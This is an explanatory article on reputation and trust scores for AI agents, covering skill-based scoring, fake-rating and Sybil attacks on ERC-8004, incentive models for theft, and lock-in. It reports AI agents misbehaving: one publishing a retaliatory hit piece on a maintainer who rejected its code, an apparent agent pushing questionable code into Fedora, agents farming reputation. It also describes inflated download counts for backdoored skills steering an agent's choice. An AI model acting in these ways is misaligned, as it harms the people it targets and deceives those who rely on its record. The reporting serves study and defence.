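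General scores have a second advantage, because narrowing a record to match your job more closely leaves less evidence. B's 95 successes in 100 payments put its true success rate between about 89% and 98%. If B had made ten payments in each of ten currencies, nine successes in the ten yen payments would be compatible with any rate from about 55% to almost 100%.

### Borrowing from related tasks

*Partial pooling* is a compromise in which a score for one task also draws on related tasks, at a lower weight. Xia and Wang estimate how well an agent performs skill *k* as

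score(*k*) = Σ *W*(*k*, *m*) × *n*(*m*) × *o*(*m*) / Σ *W*(*k*, *m*) × *n*(*m*).

The sums run over every skill *m*. Here *n* is the number of jobs the agent has done with that skill, and *o* is its average result on them. The weight *W* is how much a job using skill *m* counts as evidence about skill *k*, and it equals 1 when *m* and *k* are the same.

Suppose B's 100 payments were all in dollars, and it has since made five in yen, four of which succeeded. If a dollar payment counts a tenth as much as a yen payment and translations don't count, B's score for yen is (4 + 0.1 × 95) / (5 + 0.1 × 100), or 0.90. Using the yen payments alone would give 0.80, and counting every job equally would give 0.95. A universal score is the special case in which a translation counts as much as a yen payment in predicting success with yen payments.

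The weights can come from data. If agents that do well in dollars also tend to do well in yen, dollar payments should count for more when scoring an agent on yen payments. In Xia and Wang's analysis, borrowing evidence this way beats the alternatives only when agents differ a lot by skill, there is little direct evidence for each skill, and results on the skills are correlated. Raising the borrowing strength above about 0.1 added little accuracy. They also provide a test that uses existing logs to check whether choosing agents by skill is worthwhile.

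Borrowing can also give a high score to an agent with no record in the task. An agent with no yen payments and one successful dollar payment gets (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1), or 1.00, which beats B's 0.90. Lowering the weight doesn't help, because it cancels out. In Xia and Wang's experiment, an attacker with a perfect record in one easy skill and none in the target skill won the work. The average gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best agent for each skill rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

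Their remedy is to borrow no evidence from other skills for an agent that has no direct evidence in the target skill, which reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Another option is to start every agent's record with ten imaginary yen payments, five of them successful. B's score would then fall to 0.74, and the newcomer would need 93 perfect dollar payments, instead of one, to overtake B.

### Does ability come with honesty and caution?

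Even if one factor explains much of an agent's ability, it may not explain whether the agent tells the truth, keeps to its limits or refuses harmful work. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, but more of it points against a single factor for good conduct.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best evidence for using a single number. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, and a single component explained 60.2% of the variation. Only self-preservation showed the opposite pattern, and only slightly. Scores on the general component correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so ability could account for about half of the differences between models' scores.

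Petrova and Burden warn that they had fewer models than behaviours, and that developers may train for all these behaviours together. The scoring method could also make separate behaviours look more alike than they are, if the judge formed a general impression of each model. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the conversations, and although its scores agreed well with human raters' scores, it seldom picked out the same specific faults.

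For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if both used a language model as judge. Sharing this method predicted agreement better than being meant to measure the same thing. Across the whole collection, capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that those safety benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts.

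A larger sample of models also counts against a single safety score. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). The names are somewhat imprecise, because one of the two benchmarks behind "truthfulness" was designed to test refusals.

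Tests made for agents also disagree. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ranked the same 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between the measures. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first at not completing harmful tasks but last at recognising harmless behaviour, which it identified correctly 4% of the time. As with the break-in tests, the first-place result may partly reflect a lack of skill.

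Wang and colleagues also show that a headline score can rank a useless program above better models. One of the benchmarks asks models to judge records of agents' actions, 52.7% of which are unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though all of those models could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

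A model's ability does not reliably predict its conduct. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their rating on LMArena, a common measure of general ability, whereas Petrova and Burden found 0.72. The two studies used different tests and different measures of ability, so neither figure is conclusive. *PropensityBench* also found that models behaved worse in some fields, especially cybersecurity, than in others, which fits the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra.

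A single caution score would be a problem even with perfect data, because users want different amounts of caution. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A homework service for children may accept many needless refusals, but a hospital pharmacist who asks which dose of a drug is lethal needs an answer. Whoever combines needless refusals and harmful answers into one score has to favour one of these users, whereas two separate numbers would let each of them choose.

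## How are trust scores faked?

People fake trust scores by inventing raters, bribing or pressuring real ones, or dropping an identity once its record turns bad. Separate scores for payments and translations offer little protection, since anyone who can fake one can usually fake the other.

### The main tactics

The operator of a payment agent that fails most of its transfers could open 100 client accounts and praise the agent from each, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. Creating a new identity takes almost no resources in an open network where an identity is just a cryptographic key, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) points out.

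*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is about 90 agents per person. A rating system that treats each agent as a separate opinion gives the owner of 90 agents 90 votes, even though running that many isn't fraud. An attacker can also take over other people's agents and vote through them. Those agents have genuine histories, so they are probably harder to spot than new accounts.

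In *collusion*, separate parties inflate one another's ratings, so proof that every account belongs to a different person doesn't stop it. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a marketplace with a group of 5 to 10 agents that mostly called one another and were slightly slower and riskier than average. A ranking based only on usage favoured the group most, while one that also considered how well agents did their work gave it much less weight. In *bad-mouthing*, the opposite tactic, someone leaves false complaints about a competitor.

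Operators can also buy praise from real clients. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, by Jurca and Faltings, studies a countermeasure that pays reviewers according to how their reports relate to other buyers' reports. If most transfers fail, a bribed client who reports success will tend to disagree with the others and earn less. The method can fail if the buyers agree on the same lie, so Jurca and Faltings look for payments that resist collusion.

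Retaliation suppresses honest complaints. When ERC-8004 still required agents to authorise their reviewers, De Rossi and colleagues didn't let agents withdraw this permission, because every bad rating would have given an agent a reason to do so. ERC-8004 later dropped the authorisation step, which removed this way to retaliate but also let raters who have never used an agent score it. Agents can still retaliate by refusing to serve a critic again.

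*Whitewashing* leaves the bad record intact but detaches it from the offender. Under Hood's format for AGTP, an agent with a score of 0.30 would gain by registering again, since newcomers start at 0.40 or more, unless the issuer could tell who was behind the new name. (A party can also earn an honest record and then exploit it, but none of the ratings in that case are false.)

### What the mathematics rules out

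Three results show how far clever scoring can go against these tactics, and what a system needs besides.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. Suppose the Osaka directory asked every agent to solve a puzzle that keeps one computer busy for a minute. Forty answers would prove that there were forty computers only if every participant had the same computing power and all solved the puzzle in the same minute. An operator with a data centre could answer for thousands of agents. If the directory tested agents one after another, one laptop could answer for all of them.

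An authority that certifies identities could prevent Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen ones. For AI agents, it would make more sense to certify operators than individual agents, since one operator may have good reasons to run many agents.

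*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines whitewashing. In its model, players can change names freely and sometimes misbehave by mistake. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built a reputation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour produces much more cooperation.

Suppose an agent can steal a $400 transfer and then register again for ten cents. Clients can make this theft unprofitable by imposing dues, paying every newcomer $1 less per transfer for its first 400 transfers. But each honest newcomer also loses $400.

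The result doesn't apply if replacing a name is expensive or impossible. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, lists payments for identifiers and commitments to a single identifier. An entry fee of $400 would deter the thief as effectively as the dues did, but it would shut out honest operators who can't afford it. A refundable stake would be easier on honest newcomers, who would lose only the use of the money for a while.

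Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no *symmetric* reputation system can be fully Sybil-proof. Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if shuffling everyone's labels doesn't change the scores, so a score depends only on who rated whom and how. The theorem assumes that an attacker can create unlimited identities and any ratings among them.

The operator of the worst agent in the directory could create a fake copy of every agent and client, then reproduce every rating between them. The copied network would have the same shape as the real one, so a formula based only on shape would have to give the best fake agent the same score as the best real agent.

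This theorem doesn't apply to a system that treats some participants differently from the start. EigenTrust, a well-known algorithm for file-sharing networks, weights each participant's opinion by that participant's reputation and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In every round, it also returns some reputation to a few participants whom the designers trusted in advance. The copied network gets none of that reputation unless a real participant vouches for one of the fakes. However, somebody has to choose the trusted participants, and they become valuable targets for bribery. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that EigenTrust also assumes fairly stable identities and doesn't address agents whose code changes.

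A second way to avoid this problem is to compute a separate score for each user, starting from the parties the user already trusts. *Maximum-flow* methods treat trust as water in pipes, where each pipe's capacity reflects how much one party trusts the next. An agent's score is the largest amount that can flow from the user to the agent. If honest agents have extended a total of 3 units of trust to a group of fakes, no fake can score above 3. Adding more fakes doesn't raise this limit, because it doesn't widen the pipes leading into the group. *AgentValve* (2026) uses this property to limit payments.

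In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to payment histories covering 157 days and 66 million agent transactions, worth $6.1 million, on 16 blockchains. They rated each provider by the payment paths linking it to a buyer's trusted network, then simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. But the average payment was only about nine cents, so 20% of a buyer's spending may not be much money. The method also gives a buyer who has never paid anyone no trusted network to start from.

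A system that falls outside Cheng and Friedman's theorem isn't necessarily safe. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter conditions than Cheng and Friedman's for networks in which agents do work for one another.

### What happened on ERC-8004

ERC-8004 had none of these protections built in when Xiong and colleagues studied it. They collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, the fees paid and related payments.

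| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
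| Rated agents with any unflagged rating | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

The second row counts services that agents declared in their files, so the share that worked may be lower. Across the three blockchains, only about 6,000 of 34,461 rated agents still had any ratings after the researchers removed ratings from flagged reviewers.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's first coins came from. A new blockchain account usually needs some of the chain's currency to pay fees, so someone else has to fund it first. The researchers identified each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's own first funder, and grouped reviewers whose trails led back to the same account. They also joined groups across the three blockchains. They ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because such programs may serve many unrelated people.

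Some groups of reviewers looked automated. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who left 21,863 ratings on 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. The group produced about three quarters of the chain's feedback. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a perfect 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The main rule doesn't count contracts as funders, so it would miss this group unless something else linked the accounts.

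Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by 9. On Ethereum, the inflation was strongest among agents with a declared service, the ones a client would be most likely to hire. Xiong and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as automated "reputation seeding".

### How cheap is a false rating?

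The median fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker who wants to raise the average to *t* on a scale that ends at 100 needs

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings. An agent with 1,000 ratings and an average of 41 would need 4,900 of them to reach 90, which would cost about $13 on Base. Few agents have anything like 1,000 ratings. The median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90.

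Attacking a competitor can be even cheaper, because the contract doesn't limit ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Among agents on Base with payments that the researchers could attribute to them, the median had received only $0.70, but that is still 259 times the cost of one rating.

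### Were the flagged reviewers really fake?

Some of the flagged reviews may not be fake. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often their rule flags independent reviewers, and a shared funder can have innocent explanations. Customers of an exchange that pays out withdrawals from one account would look like a single group. So would new users who get a few cents for fees from a marketplace, or the 20 accounts a monitoring company uses to test thousands of agents honestly. The researchers write "coordinated Sybil behavior" in the abstract but use the more careful "candidate coordinated campaign" in the body.

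On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and 713 of these were from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such claims mean little, because anyone can type one in. Yet they also matched 669 of the 770 to real payments, nearly all through one marketplace's escrow account, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings had real payments behind them. The payment data don't show whether these reviewers were paying their own agents to make them look busy or were real customers whose accounts the marketplace had funded.

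Even if half of the flagged reviewers were innocent, between 30% and 45% of all reviewers on each chain would still be suspect. There is also evidence against the ratings apart from the flags. At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of digital-dollar payment that agents there commonly accept, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This test would miss clients who paid another way or used a free service, but it counted payments to anyone, not just to the agent under review.

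### Do faked numbers change what people do?

Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether false ratings led anyone to lose money, but two demonstrations on ClawHub suggest that fake popularity can attract real users. ClawHub is a public registry of *skills*, which are add-ons made of instructions and code for the AI assistant now called OpenClaw. The registry showed each skill's download count.

In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a harmless backdoor and inflated its download count to more than 4,000. Developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the skill, called "What Would Elon Do", only notified users that they had been hacked.

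Researchers at the security company Silverfort tried something similar in March. ClawHub had limited repeated downloads by then, but they found a way around the limits. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that their email and calendar skill rose to the top of its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. The skill sent back only the user's name and network domain. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and cited the skill's high score. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it.

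Silverfort offers a tool that screens skills, so it has an interest in people taking the danger seriously. Neither demonstration included an identical skill with an honest download count, so it is unclear how many people would have installed the skills without the inflated counts. The OpenClaw agent's choice is stronger evidence of the count's effect, because the count fed directly into the score the agent relied on.

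### Can readers do the filtering?

The ERC-8004 specification, which Ethereum publishes, describes its contribution as making ratings public in a shared format, and leaves it to other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. It never claims that the raw average is safe, and the deployed contract calculates an average only after the reader names the reviewers to include.

The measurements support part of this reply. Xiong and colleagues could trace 80 accounts to one operator only because the records were public, and a private marketplace could have hidden the same pattern. But the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers hadn't emerged by the time of the study. A few projects, such as Helixa on Base, calculate their own scores, but these help only the people who use them. More importantly, removing bad ratings doesn't produce good ones. On Base, filtering would leave 87%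 of the agents that had seemed to have ratings with none.

Xiong and colleagues propose changes to the standard. A registry should hide agents that fail a basic check that they are live, and each tag should have a fixed unit and range. The default score should be a median or a trimmed average, with a cap on how much any one reviewer can contribute (one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times). Every rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Influence should cost more when more money depends on the score, for instance by requiring a stake that a dishonest reviewer loses. The contract should also group accounts by funder or verified identity and limit each group's influence.

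The researchers haven't built or tested these repairs, and several have obvious workarounds. A median stops one absurd rating from wrecking a score, but the average rated agent on Base has about four ratings, so five fakes would outvote them for less than two cents. An operator can create a genuine payment record by paying its own agent and getting most of the money back. A cap on each funder would push attackers to fund their accounts from several sources, and thousands of honest customers of one exchange might have to share a single vote. The caps and the stake look most useful together, because five fakes would then need five separate funders and five deposits.

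### What permanence makes worse

Most of these problems would affect any rating, even one that expired quickly. The oldest record in Xiong and colleagues' data was less than four months old, so the faults they found can't be due to old evidence.

A successful fake lasts longer in a permanent score, but a score that drops old ratings costs less to fake. The agent whose average rose from 41 to 90 with the help of 4,900 false ratings would still have a permanent score of about 59 after 10,000 more honest ratings averaging 41. A score based only on the latest 1,000 ratings would have returned to 41 long before then. However, 831 perfect ratings would have been enough to raise that score to 90, at a cost of about $2 instead of $13.

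False complaints do more harm if they count just as much years later as when they were filed. If a competitor files false complaints against an agent on ERC-8004, the agent can reply to them but can't clear them from its record.

A permanent bad score also encourages whitewashing. An agent that needs thousands of good transfers to recover has a strong reason to start again under a new name if new names are easy to get. If complaints counted for less over time, its operator might prefer to keep the old name and improve the service.

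None of this is an argument for deleting the ratings themselves. Xiong and colleagues could detect the groups only by comparing months of records, and a marketplace that keeps such records can recalculate its scores whenever someone exposes a new group of fakes.

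## When does a good reputation make cheating more profitable?

A good reputation makes cheating more profitable when it adds more to what an agent can steal today than to what the agent can earn by staying honest. This can happen even when every rating is true. Suppose the 0.93 agent in the Osaka directory earned its score fairly, and clients now trust it with $5,000 a day. Its operator collects a fee on each transfer and would lose that income by stealing the money, but could now take $5,000, while a newcomer might get $100.

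### The model

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models these two forces. An agent's reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The score *F* is how well clients have rated the agent, and the maturity *M* is how much evidence supports the rating, with recent evidence counting more. Together they determine the volume *v*(*F*, *M*), the value clients entrust to the agent in each period. In the paper's simulations, *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*, so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of only 0.04 attracts a fifth of the maximum volume.

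In each period the agent either stays honest or cheats. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on every dollar of volume and decides how much to spend on doing the job well, which affects its later ratings. An agent that cheats takes a share *θ* of the volume, pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and continues with a worse reputation. The discount factor *β* is the value today of a dollar earned next period. If *β* is 0.95, $1 in every period, starting now, is worth $20 today.

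The market may also require the agent to post a stake equal to a share *κ* of the volume. The agent loses this stake if it cheats. Each dollar locked up costs an honest agent *a* per period, because it could have earned a return elsewhere.

Gatta and colleagues define *temptation* as the value of cheating now minus the value of staying honest for now, assuming the agent makes the best choices afterwards. The agent does better by cheating now if temptation is above zero.

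### Which way temptation moves

Temptation is hard to calculate in general, because each choice changes the reputation on which later choices depend. It becomes simple if reputation moves so slowly that one more job hardly affects it. An honest agent then keeps roughly the same volume, so its fees are worth *fv* / (1 − *β*) in total. A cheat gets *θv* at once, plus whatever a fresh start is worth, which doesn't depend on how good the old reputation was. After adding the stake, the direction of temptation depends on the sign of

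(*θ* − *κ*)(1 − *β*) − *f* + *aκ*.

If this is positive, temptation rises with reputation. If it is negative, temptation falls.

For an agent that could steal everything it handles (*θ* = 1), with *β* = 0.95 and no stake, a 2% fee gives 0.05 − 0.02 = +0.03, so temptation rises with volume. Each extra dollar of volume adds a dollar to the possible theft, but the two cents it earns in fees each period are worth only 40 cents today. A 10% fee gives 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so temptation falls, because the fees on an extra dollar are then worth $2 today.

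In this example, the sign changes at a fee of 5%. If *β* were 0.99, it would change at 1%, so an operator who cares more about future income needs a smaller fee to stay honest. Capping how much the agent can take at once, for instance with per-task limits, lowers *θ*, which also reduces the fee needed. If the agent with the 2% fee could steal only 30% of its volume, the formula would give −0.005.

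A permanent score built on many ratings is close to this slow-moving case. After 1,000 ratings, the next one has a weight of about 0.001 in a plain average. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model with an update weight of 0.001, the boundary between honesty and cheating almost matched the one given by the simple formula. As they raised the weight towards 0.2, the gap between the two boundaries grew, and temptation no longer moved in one direction everywhere. The model only roughly matches permanent scores, because it keeps the update weight constant and lets old evidence fade.

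### Rising temptation doesn't mean that cheating pays

The formula gives the direction of temptation but not its level, which also depends on what happens after the theft. Suppose re-entering the market costs an operator $1,000, and clients then entrust the new identity with $100 per period. With the 2% fee and no stake, the slow-moving version of the model gives these values:

| Volume per period | Staying honest | Stealing once, then starting again |
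|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $400 | $38 |
| $1,600 | $640 | $638 |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $4,038 |

The temptation to steal increases with each row of the table, but theft is profitable only above about $1,600. An operator seeking the most profit would therefore behave perfectly while the agent's volume was small and steal once it had grown. Until the theft, clients couldn't tell this operator from an honest one by their records, which would be the same.

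With the 10% fee, temptation can also fall as reputation grows. If a new identity costs nothing and attracts $100 straight away, an operator could steal $100 under a new name in every period. Theft would then pay for any agent with a volume below $1,900, and only better-established agents would have a reason to stay honest.

### What a stake changes

Suppose the agent with the 2% fee has to put up a stake, and locking it up costs 1% of the stake per period (*a* = 0.01). The formula becomes 0.03 − 0.04*κ*, which reaches zero when the stake is 75% of volume. At that level, stealing an extra dollar brings in 25 cents after the agent loses the stake. Handling the dollar honestly brings in 1.25 cents per period after the cost of the stake, and that income stream is also worth 25 cents today.

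Smaller stakes still help. In the example with the $1,000 re-entry cost, a 50% stake raises the volume at which theft becomes profitable from about $1,600 to about $4,900, and a 75% stake makes theft unprofitable at any volume.

Gatta and colleagues also calculate the stake that would make stealing no more profitable than working honestly over a single period. In this example, it is about 99% of volume if re-entry is free. The gap between 99% and 75% gives a rough idea of how much the prospect of future fees reduces the required stake.

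If locking up a dollar of stake costs more than 1 − *β* per period, which is five cents in this example, a larger stake moves the formula towards rising temptation, because it reduces honest income by more than it reduces the gain from theft. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the slow-moving limit, a larger stake never makes an otherwise honest agent cheat as long as the lock-up cost per dollar staked is below the fee per dollar handled. They don't settle what happens when the lock-up cost is above the fee.

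A stake can also make honest agents worse at their jobs. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that never cheat, a larger stake can reduce effort but can't increase it, because it makes the extra business that good work attracts less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A higher score has the same effect on effort as a larger stake, because the agent has less left to gain, while greater maturity has the opposite effect.

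The model also assumes that an operator who cheats always loses the stake. If the people who judge disputes recognised only half of all thefts, a cheating operator with a 75% stake would expect to lose 37.5% of the volume, and the temptation to cheat in the example would again rise with reputation.

### A good record that survives a theft

An agent with 930 successes in 1,000 transfers could steal the next payment and still have a permanent score of 0.93. Gatta and colleagues show that cheating becomes more attractive the more of its good standing an agent keeps afterward. They compare an agent that keeps its identity after cheating and takes one very bad rating with an agent that has to start again with a low score and almost no record.

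Their proof holds the value of future business constant, although in a real market that value would depend on the rule. To check the full effect, they solved the model numerically with a fee of 6% and a stealable share of 70%, and measured the proportion of all combinations of score and maturity at which cheating was profitable. This proportion was generally smaller when cheats had to start again than when they kept their identity. Larger stakes and a higher *β* also generally reduced it.

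In a second set of runs, with *β* at 0.9 and a lock-up cost of 3%, the formula gives +0.01 without a stake and changes sign at a stake of about 14%. Gatta and colleagues tried stakes of 0, 10, 20 and 30%. Without a stake, honesty was more profitable at some reputations and theft at others. With a large enough stake in this range, theft was no longer more profitable at any reputation.

These results support cutting an agent's score sharply after a proven theft, instead of averaging the theft in with the good jobs. But because of whitewashing, a sharp cut deters theft only if a new identity is expensive or slow to build up.

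### Why a reputation for honesty wears away

Gatta and colleagues ask when an agent will use its good reputation to profit from cheating. An older result in game theory suggests that some reputations can't last even if nobody plans one big theft. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that a player can't forever keep a reputation for behaviour that wouldn't be in its interest if everyone knew what kind of player it was.

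The setting has one long-lived player whose type the others don't know. In a market for payments, clients might think that an agent is either built to always be honest or run by someone who steals when theft is profitable. They see results but not the conduct behind them, so they can't be sure whether a missing payment was a theft or a bank error. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), a follow-up by the same three economists, summarises the other main assumptions. The monitoring is public, so everyone sees the same imperfect evidence, and the long-lived player faces a series of short-lived opponents, such as clients who each care only about their own transfer.

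If 2% of an honest agent's transfers fail through bad luck, a calculating operator could steal another 1% and blame the bank. While clients are nearly certain that the agent is honest, one more failure hardly changes their minds, so each theft does little damage to the operator's reputation. But after 10,000 transfers, clients would expect about 200 failures from an honest agent and would have seen about 300, a gap too large to blame on luck. Because the operator gains by stealing while clients trust it, it will eventually expose itself. Its reputation can last only if honesty would be its best choice even with clients who knew it was calculating.

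A long record is therefore most reassuring to a client when something else, such as high fees or a stake, already makes honesty profitable. The theorem concerns the long run and doesn't imply that the loss will come soon, so a reputation might still keep an operator honest for years. It also applies poorly when a player's type can change, as an agent's can when its operator changes its configuration.

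### Trust built in three years and in two weeks

The attack on xz-utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, is a well-known case of someone misusing a good record. The tools are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, but a few *maintainers* decide what to accept and publish. According to Kikar's *אין לנו כלים להתמודד* ("We have no tools to cope"), the attacker built up trust for almost three years before the attack came to light in 2024. The attacker wanted to insert a backdoor that would give remote control of Linux servers. The attack was discovered by chance shortly before it could reach millions of systems.

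The attacker needed the record to gain authority. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious releases came from an account the project already trusted. According to an alert on the website of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, the backdoor was hidden in a test file that people couldn't read the way they read source code. The alert also lists warning signs of similar takeovers, including little-known people asking to become maintainers and endorsements from other unknown accounts.

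In early 2026 an AI agent built up an open-source record far more quickly. It opened an account on the code-hosting site GitHub on 1 February under the name Kai Gritun. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Kikar reports that 22 projects accepted its changes. The agent then emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for Socket. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, in which the agent mentioned its accepted changes to OpenClaw and said it wanted to contribute to more projects.

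Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could be used to prepare supply-chain attacks. That is possible, but these facts don't show that anyone planned one. The agent told Lawson that it was an AI, and TechNadu reports that it was looking for paid work. Freelancers also point to past jobs when they look for work. Contributors may also want a better CV. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, suspects in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that many people now use AI to fill their GitHub profiles because recruiters look at them.

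Whatever the motive, losing a reputation costs less in Gatta and colleagues' model when it can be rebuilt quickly. If a good record brings in $1,000 a month, losing it costs up to $36,000 when replacing it takes three years, but about $500 when it takes two weeks.

The comparison with xz-utils is limited because an accepted change doesn't give its author the right to publish releases, and a maintainer can still inspect the next one. But the maintainer may inspect it less thoroughly if the contributor's name is familiar. A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, described in Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), found that projects without rules on AI-assisted code often rely on knowing the contributor or on reading the code, and about a quarter have no check.

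A thief can also take over someone else's good reputation instead of building one. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that in May 2026 a developer on Fedora, a version of Linux, found that an apparent AI agent had been reassigning bug reports and had persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into the system's installer. The account's owner, Giovannini (2026), wrote on the project's mailing list that someone had compromised his credentials and that the actions weren't his. If so, the threat of losing a good reputation could hardly have deterred the intruder, because the reputation was someone else's.

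### Who is tempted, and who pays?

The agent in Gatta and colleagues' model weighs every theft against all its future income. An AI agent built on a language model may not do this. Its operator is more likely to, but people also care about things other than money. Volunteer maintainers earn no fee, so *f* is zero and the formula predicts that their temptation will grow with every increase in trust. Yet few trusted maintainers carry out attacks like the one on xz-utils, which is partly why such attacks are notable.

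An agent may also do harm that profits nobody. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes rejecting a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then researched his past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. No fee or stake in the model would explain that, so a market that makes theft unprofitable still needs other protection against agents that misbehave.

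Clients are also passive in the model. They entrust more to an agent as its reputation improves, without considering whether this makes theft worthwhile. Clients could keep the total below the level at which theft becomes profitable, $1,600 in the earlier example, but each would need to know how much the others had entrusted to the same agent. Fifty clients who each entrust $100 would together give the agent $5,000 that it could steal.

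Gatta and colleagues do not fit their model to data from a working market. The payments that Xiong and colleagues traced on Base were tiny, which suggests that most of today's agents may have little worth stealing.

The law could deter theft as well. Gatta and colleagues deliberately study operators whom nobody can identify and punish, but many operators are registered companies. The threat of having to repay victims works like a deposit, without tying up the operator's money. With a 2% fee and no actual deposit, a better reputation stops making theft more tempting once the operator has a 60% chance of having to return what it stole. If the operator also risked fines or prison, a lower chance would be enough.

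Victims first have to find the operator. When The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, nobody had claimed responsibility for the agent MJ Rathbun, which was still active on GitHub. The operator later came forward, according to a post by Shambaugh, but someone who had stolen money would have less reason to do so. Even an operator with a known name and address can repay only what it still has. A small company that handles $5,000 a day and keeps $200 in the bank has little to lose in court, so its clients would still need a stake or a limit on what it can take.

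## How do early ratings lock agents in or out?

Early ratings can decide who gets work because agents need ratings to find clients and need clients to earn ratings. An agent with a high score attracts jobs, and the ratings from those jobs add to its record. An agent with a low score, or none, gets few chances to show that it deserves a better one. *Lock-in* occurs when later evidence hardly changes who gets hired. This can happen even if every rating is honest and no operator cheats.

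### An incumbent and a newcomer

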